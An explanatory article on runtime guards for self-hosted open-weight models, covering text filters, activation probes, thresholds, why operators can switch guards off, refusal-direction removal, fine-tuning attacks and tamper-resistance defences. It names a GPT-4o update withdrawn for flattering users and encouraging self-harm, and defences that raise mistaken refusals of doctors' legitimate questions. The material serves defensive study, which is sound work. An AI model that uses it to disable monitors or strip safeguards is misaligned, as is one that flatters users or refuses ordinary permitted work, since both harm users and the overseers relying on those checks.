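# Tampering with and bypassing runtime guards in open-weight and self-hosted AI models

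## What a guard layer is and where it sits in a self-hosted model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and change. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. People often call these models open source, although most developers don't release the training data or training code. In a self-hosted deployment, someone runs such a model on machines they control. The operator is whoever controls the machine and its software, such as a hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building or one person with a good graphics card.

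A guard layer is any check that runs alongside a model and can flag, block or alter its behaviour. Operators add guards because safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, still lets some of those requests through. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built monitors at Google DeepMind for this reason. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they write that refusal training alone would be simpler, but current methods are not robust enough. Guards also have weaknesses, because users look for ways to bypass them and operators can remove them.

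### One request and the places to stop it

Suppose a firm runs gpt-oss-120b on its own server as an assistant for its staff, and someone asks the assistant for an email that imitates a bank and collects passwords. The firm runs the model with vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine (a program that loads a model and feeds it many people's requests at once).

Before the model receives any text, the firm can send it to an external filter, a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs. A typical example is Meta's Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model used only to classify messages against a list of hazards. If the filter labels a request unsafe, the model never runs. Such a filter works with any model, including one the firm can reach only over the internet, but Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that it can examine only text.

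If the filter lets the request through, the engine splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model processes them layer by layer. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and a guard that reads them is called an internal monitor. At the last token of the request, the model has processed the whole request but written none of the reply, so a monitor can act at that point. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, read activations at that token and at the last formatting token before the reply, where they may already show whether the model will answer or refuse.

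vLLM gives operators no access to activations by default. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a plug-in from IBM that adds it, with two modes. The passive mode copies chosen activations out for a monitor and leaves the reply alone. The active mode changes them while the model runs, which is called steering. A steering rule could push a doubtful request towards refusal instead of cutting it off.

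Khatri's library, also called Undercurrent, lets the operator run a monitor on live traffic either inline, where it can stop the reply, or separately, where it only records. If an inline monitor crashes or takes too long, the operator's settings determine whether the reply continues unchecked ("fail open") or stops ("fail closed"). On vLLM, at least one more token usually comes out after an inline monitor fires. When the engine waits for a slow monitor, every other request in the same batch waits too, which gives operators with heavy traffic a reason to prefer the mode that only records.

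The model then begins its reply, and its safety training may produce a refusal. The refusal comes from the same weights that would otherwise write the email, not from a separate component. If the model does write the email, an external filter can still check the text as it streams out. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a filter at Anthropic that checks each reply together with the request, because attackers had learned to make models disguise replies so that they look harmless on their own.

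The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mainly distinguishes safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from those that a deployer adds at run time. Internal monitors and external filters both belong to the second group, but they differ in what they read and how portable they are. An operator can move a text filter to a new model in an afternoon, whereas a monitor depends on the activations of the model it came from.

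### Activations, directions and probes

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and every layer updates the list. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that each list has 2,880 numbers in the larger model, which has 36 layers. A monitor that reads the list after every layer therefore reads 103,680 numbers per token.

Suppose an operator runs a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones through a toy model whose activations are lists of three numbers, then averages the lists in each batch. The harmful requests average (3, 1, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, −1, 2), which is a direction in activation space. Each entry shows how much that number tends to rise or fall as requests go from harmless to harmful.

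A linear probe, the simplest kind of internal monitor, scores a new request by how far its activations lie along such a direction:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's own list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the results". Take w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −4.5, which puts a score of zero exactly halfway between the two averages. If the request for the fake bank email produces the activations (3, 0, 1), then

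score = (2 × 3) + (−1 × 0) + (2 × 1) − 4.5 = 3.5

A colleague's question about how banks verify their emails produces (1, 1, 1) and scores −1.5. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the fake email and lets the question through.

Subtracting averages is a crude way to choose w. Cunningham and colleagues instead fit w and b to labelled conversations and convert the score to a value between 0 and 1, so that 3.5 becomes about 0.97. The formula gives one score per token, and a prompt may have thousands of tokens, so they also had to choose how to combine the scores. A plain average can hide a short harmful passage. If ten tokens score 4 and the other 990 score −2, the average is −1.94, and the request passes. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that takes the highest score, so that the harmless tokens in a long prompt cannot lower the result. But then a single token with an unusually high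 score can cause a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens while training their probe. Both designs are compromises, and the right one depends on how long the prompts are.

Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only added work is the probe's own multiplication and addition. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small 4-billion-parameter model as an external filter takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

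Steering changes h by adding some multiple of a direction like the one a probe measures along. Adding (2, −1, 2) once to the colleague's (1, 1, 1) gives (3, 0, 3), which raises the score from −1.5 to 7.5. The later layers then use the changed numbers, so the reply may change too. Whether a model refuses depends largely on one direction of this kind, so a person who can steer the model can strengthen or weaken its refusals.

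### Thresholds and the measures of success

The threshold of 0 was arbitrary. Suppose the toy probe scores three harmful requests at 3.5, 2.5 and −0.5, and four harmless ones at 1, −1.5, −2 and −3. With the threshold at −1, the probe flags all three harmful requests and one harmless one, for a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. With the threshold at 2, there are no false alarms, but the probe misses one harmful request. No threshold classifies all seven correctly, because one harmless request scores higher than one of the harmful ones.

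AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that overlap without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The seven requests make twelve harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in eleven of them, so the toy probe's AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

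A guard can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages, then tested them on 647 harmful requests in different wordings. On the most indirect wordings, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but flagged only 43% of the requests. Among those that the guarded model would have answered, it flagged 21%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would interrupt half the harmless users, but an operator has to pick a single threshold, and it will be one that interrupts few of them.

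How strict a guard can be depends on its traffic. On a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 wrongly flagged requests a day. Cunningham and colleagues ran their latest system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. An earlier version had flagged 0.38%. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead of one. Requests below the lower threshold pass, requests above the upper one trigger the guard, and a full language model judges those in between. They needed the full model for about 8% of cases.

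Comparisons between safeguards need the same care, since any monitor catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall. Mishra and colleagues treat the model's own refusals as a detector. They count how many harmless prompts the model refuses, set the monitor's threshold so that it flags the same number, and then compare the harmful prompts each one catches. Karne argues that catching a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway, so the detection rate should be measured on requests the model would answer. Most evaluations don't do this. Karne's condition seems right for a model with its safety training intact. Once someone has edited the refusals out, the model answers nearly everything, and the ordinary detection rate is relevant again.

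Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from the whole system under a given attack. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of about 1.4% for their best probe, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. They measured this on roughly 7,000 exchanges recorded from human testers, who were not working against that probe. An adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence, is a harder test, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not much reduce the success of such attacks.

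Attack success rates are seldom comparable across studies because researchers count successes differently. Karne samples eight replies to each request and counts it as answered if any of them complies. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of complying, the measured success rate would be 83%. In their live attack trials, Cunningham and colleagues count a reply as harmful only if it contains at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would supply.

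### What changes when the model moves to someone else's machine

In Anthropic's hosted system for Claude, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes some to an external filter (about 5.5% in the trial). The system then uses a weighted combination of the two scores to determine whether to block. Anthropic trains the model, chooses the threshold and can change any part of the system without asking its customers, who have no access to the weights or activations.

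A person who downloads an open-weight model gets its trained refusals and no other safeguard unless they install one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card reports safety tests run without any filters and encourages developers to add content safeguards suited to their own products. OpenAI warns that some businesses will have to build extra protections to match those around its hosted models. Tools exist, but they do not come ready to use. Khatri's library, for example, includes no trained probes, so an operator who wants an internal monitor must find or train a probe.

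| | Developer's hosted service | Self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Developer trains and retrains it | Comes with the download |
| Internal monitor | Developer runs it | Operator runs it, if anyone does |
| External filter | Developer runs it; customers can add their own | Operator runs it, if anyone does |
| Logs of requests and flags | Developer holds them | Operator holds them, or keeps none |
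| Fixes | Developer applies them for everyone | Each operator decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | Developer can shut the model off | Nobody can recall existing copies |

The last three rows matter most after something goes wrong. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says a hosting developer can watch usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than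 3 million times a month. A website can delist a model, which stops many casual users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

Developers also cannot see how people use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can no longer spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. If a developer finds a flaw and publishes a fix, it helps only the operators who install it.

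Self-hosting also has safety advantages. The operator can keep sensitive requests in-house and has full access to the model's activations, which a customer of a hosted service normally lacks. A careful hospital could run an internal monitor on its own model and tune it to its staff's requests. However, the same access lets a careless or hostile operator remove such a monitor.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on trained refusal, internal monitoring or external filtering mainly needs to know which is the most robust, and against whom. The answer may well differ between an employee who can only type into the firm's chat window, the administrator who runs the server, and an intruder who has broken into it.

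## What users, operators and intruders can each change

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server. Patients ask it questions through a web page, and doctors use it to summarise notes. The hospital has installed an internal monitor and a text filter. How much protection these guards give depends mostly on what someone trying to bypass them can access.

An outside user, such as a patient at the web page or a doctor who has only a chat window, can only send text and read replies. The operator here is the hospital's server administrator, who can install and stop programs, edit settings and replace the model's files. A redistributor downloads a model, alters it and publishes the altered copy. Redistributors have no access to the hospital's server, but the hospital may choose one of their copies because it handles medical text better. An intruder breaks into the server and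 takes it over.

One person can hold several of these positions. Someone who runs a model on a laptop for private use is both user and operator. An intruder with a stolen login has only that account's access, whether it belongs to a patient or the administrator. Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, an old list from the company's security response centre, makes the general point that a computer cannot distinguish a thief who logs in with a stolen password from the account's owner. Tse and colleagues also count human error among the sources of threat. An administrator who misconfigures a monitor by accident disables it as thoroughly as one who does so on purpose.

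The last column of the table is for a hypothetical setup in which a regional health authority runs a second text filter on a machine the hospital does not administer.

| | Safety training | Internal monitor on the server | Text filter on the server | Text filter at the health authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient at the web page | Can try other wordings | Can try other wordings | Can try other wordings | Can try other wordings |
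| Server administrator | Can edit the weights or load another model | Can switch it off or ignore its flags | Can switch it off or ignore its flags | Cannot change it, but can query the model without it |
| Redistributor of the hospital's copy | Can edit the weights before the hospital downloads them | Cannot reach it, but edited weights may throw off its scores | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it |
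| Intruder with the administrator's password | Same as the administrator | Same as the administrator | Same as the administrator | Same as the administrator, unless they break in there too |

### Why a guard cannot bind its own operator

A guard binds a person if that person cannot get an answer from the model without passing the check. This requires the check to run on every request and a program to act on the result. In Khatri's library, a probe can return "continue", "flag" or "abort", and only "abort" stops the reply. The operator decides which probes to load, what score triggers an abort and whether a probe can stop a reply at all. The IBM plug-in maintained by Ko and colleagues reads the activations listed in a configuration file, which the operator also controls.

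The operator decides whether a guard runs and whether to act on its result, so no guard layer in the operator's own software can restrict the operator. Even a probe that caught every harmful request would be as easy to leave out as a list of banned words. A monitor that reads the inside of the model is no harder to remove, because it is separate software and the model runs well without it.

Casper and colleagues call external safeguards "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model, so they leave output filters off their list of research problems specific to open-weight models. They mainly have filters in mind, but the same reasoning applies to probes and to computer security outside AI. Microsoft's sixth law of security is "A computer is only as secure as the administrator is trustworthy", and the wording is unchanged in the second version of the list, published in *The immutable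 laws of security*. Microsoft adds that a bad administrator can also cover their tracks, so logs on the same server are no more trustworthy than the guard.

Guards are still useful to operators. A hospital that wants its monitor will keep it running. The monitor will then catch mistakes and misuse by people who can't tamper with it, but it can't restrain anyone who has the administrator's password.

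Safety training is stored in the weights, so a model still refuses some requests after an administrator deletes all the guard code. But anyone who holds the weights can edit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both removing protective code and undoing safety training as things a malicious user can do to an open-weight model. Leaving out a filter takes a change of settings. Removing refusals takes more effort because the model itself has to be modified, but researchers have repeatedly done it with brief further training.

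Operators can also weaken safety training without trying to. According to Casper and colleagues, even fine-tuning (further training) on harmless examples can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe at release. A hospital that fine-tunes its model on discharge letters should therefore retest whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Any change the redistributor made to the model's refusals arrives with the download. Casper and colleagues also warn that when many parties handle a model, one of them can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), and it becomes hard to say who is accountable for the harm. The hospital's own guards stay intact because the redistributor has no access to them, so in this one case a guard layer is better protected than safety training. However, if the download includes a program and the hospital runs it, that program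 can do whatever the account running it can do, which may include stopping the guards.

This argument doesn't rank the safeguards for outside users. A patient can't switch any of them off, so the ranking depends on which is hardest to bypass with text alone. There are plausible arguments for different answers, and only experiments can settle the question. Rewording a request might fool a filter that sees only text while leaving the request's meaning visible in the model's activations. But the model computes those activations from the patient's text, so a patient who controls the wording has some influence over them too. A monitor may also turn out to catch mainly what the model would have refused anyway.

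### Stable Diffusion's optional filter

The image generator Stable Diffusion was an early public example of the operator's position. Stability AI announced a release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and published the model for everyone 12 days later, with a safety filter. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how the filter operated. After the model finished an image, a separate program converted the image into a list of numbers and compared it with 17 stored lists, each representing an unwanted concept. If the image's list was too close to any of them, the software blacked out the image. All 17 concepts were sexual, so the filter did not check for violence.

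The filter was not involved in generating the image. It was added to the code only three days before the public release, so the researchers who received the model earlier had been running it without a filter.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the model's filter as a classifier "included by default in the overall software package" whose parameters "can be readily adjusted". The trade publication ActuIA said more directly that people could disable it. The remaining safeguards relied on users' cooperation. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model's documentation, says the model is intended to be used with the filter on, and the licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use.

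Stability AI said the filter was there to remove images "that may not be desired by the model user", and a default is enough for that purpose. Defaults probably matter for other people too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The filter could not stop someone who wanted the images and ran the code.

### Taking the switch away from the operator

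The argument applies to guards in the operator's own software, so one response is to put the guard somewhere else. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a text filter that can run as a gateway, a separate machine that all requests and replies pass through. If the health authority runs the gateway, the hospital's administrator can't alter it.

This can help when an intruder edits the hospital's model so that it gives patients dangerous advice. As long as the patients' web page accepts only replies that have come through the authority's gateway, the filter still has a chance to catch that advice. The filter doesn't stop an administrator who wants harmful text for themselves, because they can query the model on the server or start a second copy. Wang and Li's platform also lets each request carry its own list of forbidden categories and its own sensitivity. If the hospital's software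 fills those in, the hospital can turn the filter off again.

An internal monitor is much harder to move off the administrator's server. A reply has to leave the server to reach the patient, so a gateway can read what the patient will read. Activations don't need to leave, so the administrator's software would have to send them to the authority, which would have to trust that they came from the right request. Against an operator, the one advantage text filters have over internal monitors is that they can run outside the operator's server.

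Another reply is that "the operator" is usually several people. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the old idea of separation of privilege with a drawer of launch codes that has two padlocks, so nobody can open it alone. Microsoft recommends a two-person rule for installing software, and suggests storing one system's audit records on another system with different administrators. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar rule for an AI guard in commercial use, where each new version is a configuration change that a colleague has to review. Under such a rule, a hospital administrator who wanted to raise the monitor's threshold would need a second person's approval.

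Divided duties are cheap and I'd expect them to prevent more accidents than sabotage.

Rules requiring review of changes to a guard hold only where the machine enforces them. If one administrator can log in with full rights and edit the live file, that person can skip the review. The rules also bind individuals but not the institution, so a hospital's managers, for example, can still agree to drop the monitor altogether. The rules offer limited assurance against intruders. *Persona Guardrail* reports results for users who attack the guard directly, and states that these results do not establish protection when an attacker has compromised a component of the system.

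*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses developers who claim to run a well-known guard but skip or misconfigure it. It proposes attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program is running on it, so that a user can confirm that the guard ran before a given reply. The developer can still run the model without the guard, but can no longer pretend to have used it. This helps when the recipient checks the statement and refuses replies that lack one, but nobody does that on a private laptop. The paper also stresses that proving the guard ran does not prove safety, because the guard makes mistakes.

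A stricter version would lock the model so that it runs only on approved hardware. Casper and colleagues doubt that this will be practical outside niche uses, because it requires specialised, secure machines that many developers can't afford. They also note that a model its users cannot run independently is not open-weight in the usual sense.

### Practising on an identical copy

Public weights also help the outside user. Anyone who knows which model the hospital runs can download it and attack that copy at home, with no logs, no limit on attempts and no account to lose.

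Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, and the hospital blocks an account after ten tries. An attacker with one account has about a 1% chance of success. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts on a private copy has over a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and the hospital sees only the attempt the attacker chooses to repeat on its system. A low attack success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

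The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attackers may also use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to search directly because their providers monitor use.

Practising on a copy helps an attacker only as far as the copy matches the target. Rehearsal is less reliable if the hospital has fine-tuned its model or trained its own probe, which the attacker can't download. A public filter lacks this protection, which creates a trade-off for attestation. Jin and colleagues need the guard's code to be public so that users can verify it, but publishing it also lets a dishonest developer practise against it.

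Secrecy is a weak defence once people have a copy of the guard. The Stable Diffusion package contained only the numbers for its 17 concepts, not their names, but Rando and colleagues still recovered 15 of the names exactly. They argue for publishing how safety measures work so that others can find flaws and help fix them. A hospital can reasonably use a well-studied method while keeping its own probe's weights and threshold private.

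Someone who wants a model to write a fake bank email doesn't need the hospital's server, because they can operate their own copy of the model without guards. The hospital's guards therefore serve to protect what only the hospital has, such as its patients, its records and any systems its model can act on.

### What two guards add up to

Operators often respond to the weaknesses of one guard by adding another. Suppose the hospital's internal monitor misses 10% of attacks and its text filter misses 20%. Out of 1,000 attacks from outside users, 100 get past the monitor. The share of those that the filter also misses determines the result:

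share past both = share past the monitor × share of those that also pass the filter

If the two guards err independently, the filter misses 20% of the 100 attacks that the monitor misses, so 20 attacks, or 2% of the total, get past both. If their errors overlap as much as possible, the filter misses all 100, so 10% get past both and the filter adds no protection. The figure could also fall below 2% if the filter is especially good at catching the attacks that the monitor misses.

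The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence-in-depth as several layers of independent safeguards, but independence is hard to achieve. Khatri says a probe should never be the only safety control and suggests a text classifier as an independent check. The two guards use different inputs, so they may make different mistakes. But if the hospital trained both on the same examples, an unfamiliar kind of attack could defeat both at once. The only way to find out is to run the same attacks against both guards and count how many get past both.

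Someone who can switch off both guards gets all 1,000 attacks through. Even a few such people can account for most of the successful attacks. Suppose an intruder with the administrator's password, who wants to send patients false medical advice, makes 50 of the 1,000 attacks, and outside users make the other 950. If the guards' errors are independent, 2% of the outside users' attacks succeed, which is 19. All 50 of the intruder's succeed, for a total of 69. A third independent guard on the same server, missing 10% of attacks, would cut the outside users' successes to about 2, but the intruder could switch it off too, so the total would be about 52.

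Moving the text filter to the health authority lowers the total more, to 29, without adding a guard, provided every reply to a patient has to pass through the authority's machine. The filter then misses only 20% of the intruder's 50 attacks, or 10. This assumes the filter catches the intruder's false advice as often as it catches ordinary attacks, which the hospital would have to test.

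## Experiments that remove safety training from open models

Deleting the guards on a server leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and removing those requires changing the model itself. Researchers have tested this on more than 20 open-weight models and so far have found it easy. Several teams have tried to build models whose refusals survive tampering, with limited success.

### One direction behind most refusals

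In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations. Suppressing this direction makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and amplifying it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Neither change requires retraining. People often call this method of removing refusals "abliteration", and thousands of models edited this way are now online.

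Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned crime or hate speech. Others had nothing to do with safety, such as declining a question that leaves out necessary information or assumes the model has a body.

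They computed a refusal direction for each kind and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions, w·v, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the toy model with three activations, the directions (2, −1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) each have length 3 and their dot product is 4, so their similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44. Typical pairs of refusal directions had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0, so the directions are related but clearly not the same.

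Even so, pushing a model along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect: it refused more and more requests, including harmless ones, until in most cases it refused nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in wording, so one direction might produce a legal warning and another a confused request for context. Suppressing what all eleven directions had in common removed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, which was more than suppressing any single direction did.

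Refusals seem to share a core, with smaller parts that depend on the kind of request. The shared core is a single point of failure for safety training. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing the direction behind safety refusals left many other kinds of refusal in place, which can mislead anyone checking a downloaded model. For example, a doctor who asks an edited copy an unanswerable question may get a polite refusal and wrongly conclude that the safety training is intact.

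### TamperBench

Refusal removal is only one form of tampering. An attacker can also fine-tune a model on harmful examples, and an operator can accidentally weaken its safety training while fine-tuning it for ordinary work. For years, researchers who proposed a defence chose their own attacks and scoring methods, so nobody could say which defence was best.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

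The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Eight involve further training, two on harmless data to imitate accidental tampering by an operator and six on harmful data. The ninth changes activations while the model runs. The team tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and kind of tampering, 7,560 attempts in all, and kept the most harmful result for each pairing. They scored replies with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

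Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, including the five with added defences. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Each of the six kinds of harmful training averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across all 21 models, so an attacker has several methods to choose from. The change at run time had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models. Training on harmless data raised harmfulness less than training on harmful data did, but it also caused little loss of ability. For undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two accidental kinds of training averaged 0.35.

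These scores need to be compared with the models' scores before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct's final score of 0.90 was among the highest, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering. Much of its final score is therefore due to weak original safety training.

The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested were no more resistant to tampering than smaller ones. After one kind of harmful training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The researchers call these tests preliminary, and they tested no model above 70 billion parameters. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain argues that governments buying AI for healthcare and other public services should assess models more rigorously. A hospital could reasonably ask a supplier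 for test results from before and after tampering.

### The cap on lost capability

The main results included a tampered model only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. This cap mattered for Qwen3-8B, which scored 59% before tampering and so had to stay above about 53%. When the team dropped the cap and searched only for the highest harmfulness score, the winning version of the model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro.

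A model damaged that badly may comply with every request but be useless to an attacker, who needs it to still work. StrongREJECT might not reveal the damage, because a reply can be specific and convincing but wrong. Without the cap, the search would favor broken models, and its results would overstate the danger.

The cap uses one test, MMLU-Pro, to represent general ability, and the test does this fairly well. When tampering cut MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. A bigger problem is that the cap is relative to each model's own score before tampering, which makes it hard to judge a defence that has already damaged the model. One of the five defended models, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended version. But its MMLU-Pro score before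 tampering was only 18%, against about 45% for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may come from giving poor answers.

Searching over settings also makes researchers more likely to find a weakness. If only one combination of settings in 20 defeats a defence, a researcher who tries one combination has a 5% chance of noticing the weakness, while one who tries 40 has an 87% chance. Light testing probably explains much of the field's early optimism. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (single updates to the weights), but the best of those defences lasted several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

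A worst-case search can refute a defence with one successful attack, but 40 failed attempts do not rule out that the next would succeed. Worst-case scores therefore set a minimum for the damage an attacker can do. They also slightly overstate how well any one attack works, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

The average across the malicious attacks is a better guide than the worst case to how much searching an attacker would need. For the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was 0.82 to 0.85, barely below the worst case. An attacker who picked a method almost at random and tuned it a little would do nearly as well as one who tried them all.

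### Training against simulated retraining

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, prepares a model for retraining by rehearsing it. At each stage of training, the developer simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

total = harm after the simulated attack + λ × damage to ordinary ability

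where λ is a number the developer chooses. Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model A answers 5% of harmful requests, rising to 90% after the attack, and has lost no ability. Model B answers 10%, rising to 50%, and has an ability loss of 0.3. Ordinary safety training would favour A. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, so TAR favours B. With λ = 2, B's total rises to 1.1 and A wins again. The developer has to decide how much ability to give up for resistance.

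SEAM, another defence, is meant to ensure that training a model to be harmful also makes it worse at everything else. Each training step moves the weights in whichever direction most reduces the model's errors on the training examples. SEAM prepares the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves ordinary answers.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, including TAR but not SEAM, to three base models each. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. The team also tested Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only a small share of the data was harmful. When tuned for that attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.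 Such reductions could help a hospital whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but they offer little protection against someone who means to remove the safeguards.

TAR and SEAM are both designed for attackers who retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead tried two attacks that need no training: refusal removal and manipulating how the reply begins. Refusal removal was usually more effective. The table gives the attack success rate of refusal removal on one set of harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

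| Added defence | No attack | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

The last column shows the best case for the attacker, because a request counts as answered if any of 96 attack variants worked. With one variant chosen in advance, the success rate was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

TAR looks far stronger here, but the model defended with it scored 47% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, compared with 68% for the undefended model. It would also be unwise to rely on the 26%, because refusal removal succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in a separate experiment in the same paper, again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the same benchmark.

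*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the same weakness in three other models. One had a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM's, and another had safety built into its initial training. Tampering that required no training substantially increased harmful answers in all three.

These results make sense if the model already knows how to answer harmful requests. A defence against retraining makes it harder to teach the model something harmful, but an attacker often only needs the model to stop refusing.

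### Refusing without the refusal direction

One defense is to simulate refusal removal during training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. It suppresses the refusal direction at random layers and tokens while the model learns to refuse. Because the model often can't use that direction, it has to develop other ways to refuse. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates refusal removal and changes the original weights so that removing refusals makes the model worse at producing harmful text.

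| Defence | Model | Success of refusal removal without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRefusal | Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal | Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal | Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 0% |
| ART | Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 65% |
| ART | Gemma-3-1B | 93% | 49% |

DeepRefusal's figures look much better, but the two teams used different models, requests and versions of the attack, and each tested its own defence. DeepRefusal's results also vary a lot between models, and the 36.9% on Llama 2 is a reason to be cautious about the 0.2% on Llama 3. All the models in its tests are now old.

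Both methods make a model refuse more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on harmless requests designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The model refused 20% of them when trained without suppression, 28.5% at the level of suppression they recommend, and 49.5% when the direction was suppressed throughout training. Abliteration-resistant tuning raised mistaken refusals on Gemma-3-1B from none to 11% on a set of everyday instructions. Such refusals would be a problem in a hospital, where doctors have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons.

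Neither method solves the retraining problem. Xie and colleagues leave it out of scope. Kuo and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. Combining ART with TAR lowered that to 43%, while refusal removal still succeeded 67% of the time. The combination gave the best overall result of the defences they compared, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can use whichever attack works better.

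### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these defences leave dangerous material in the model and try to keep it out of the output. The alternative is to train a model without that material.

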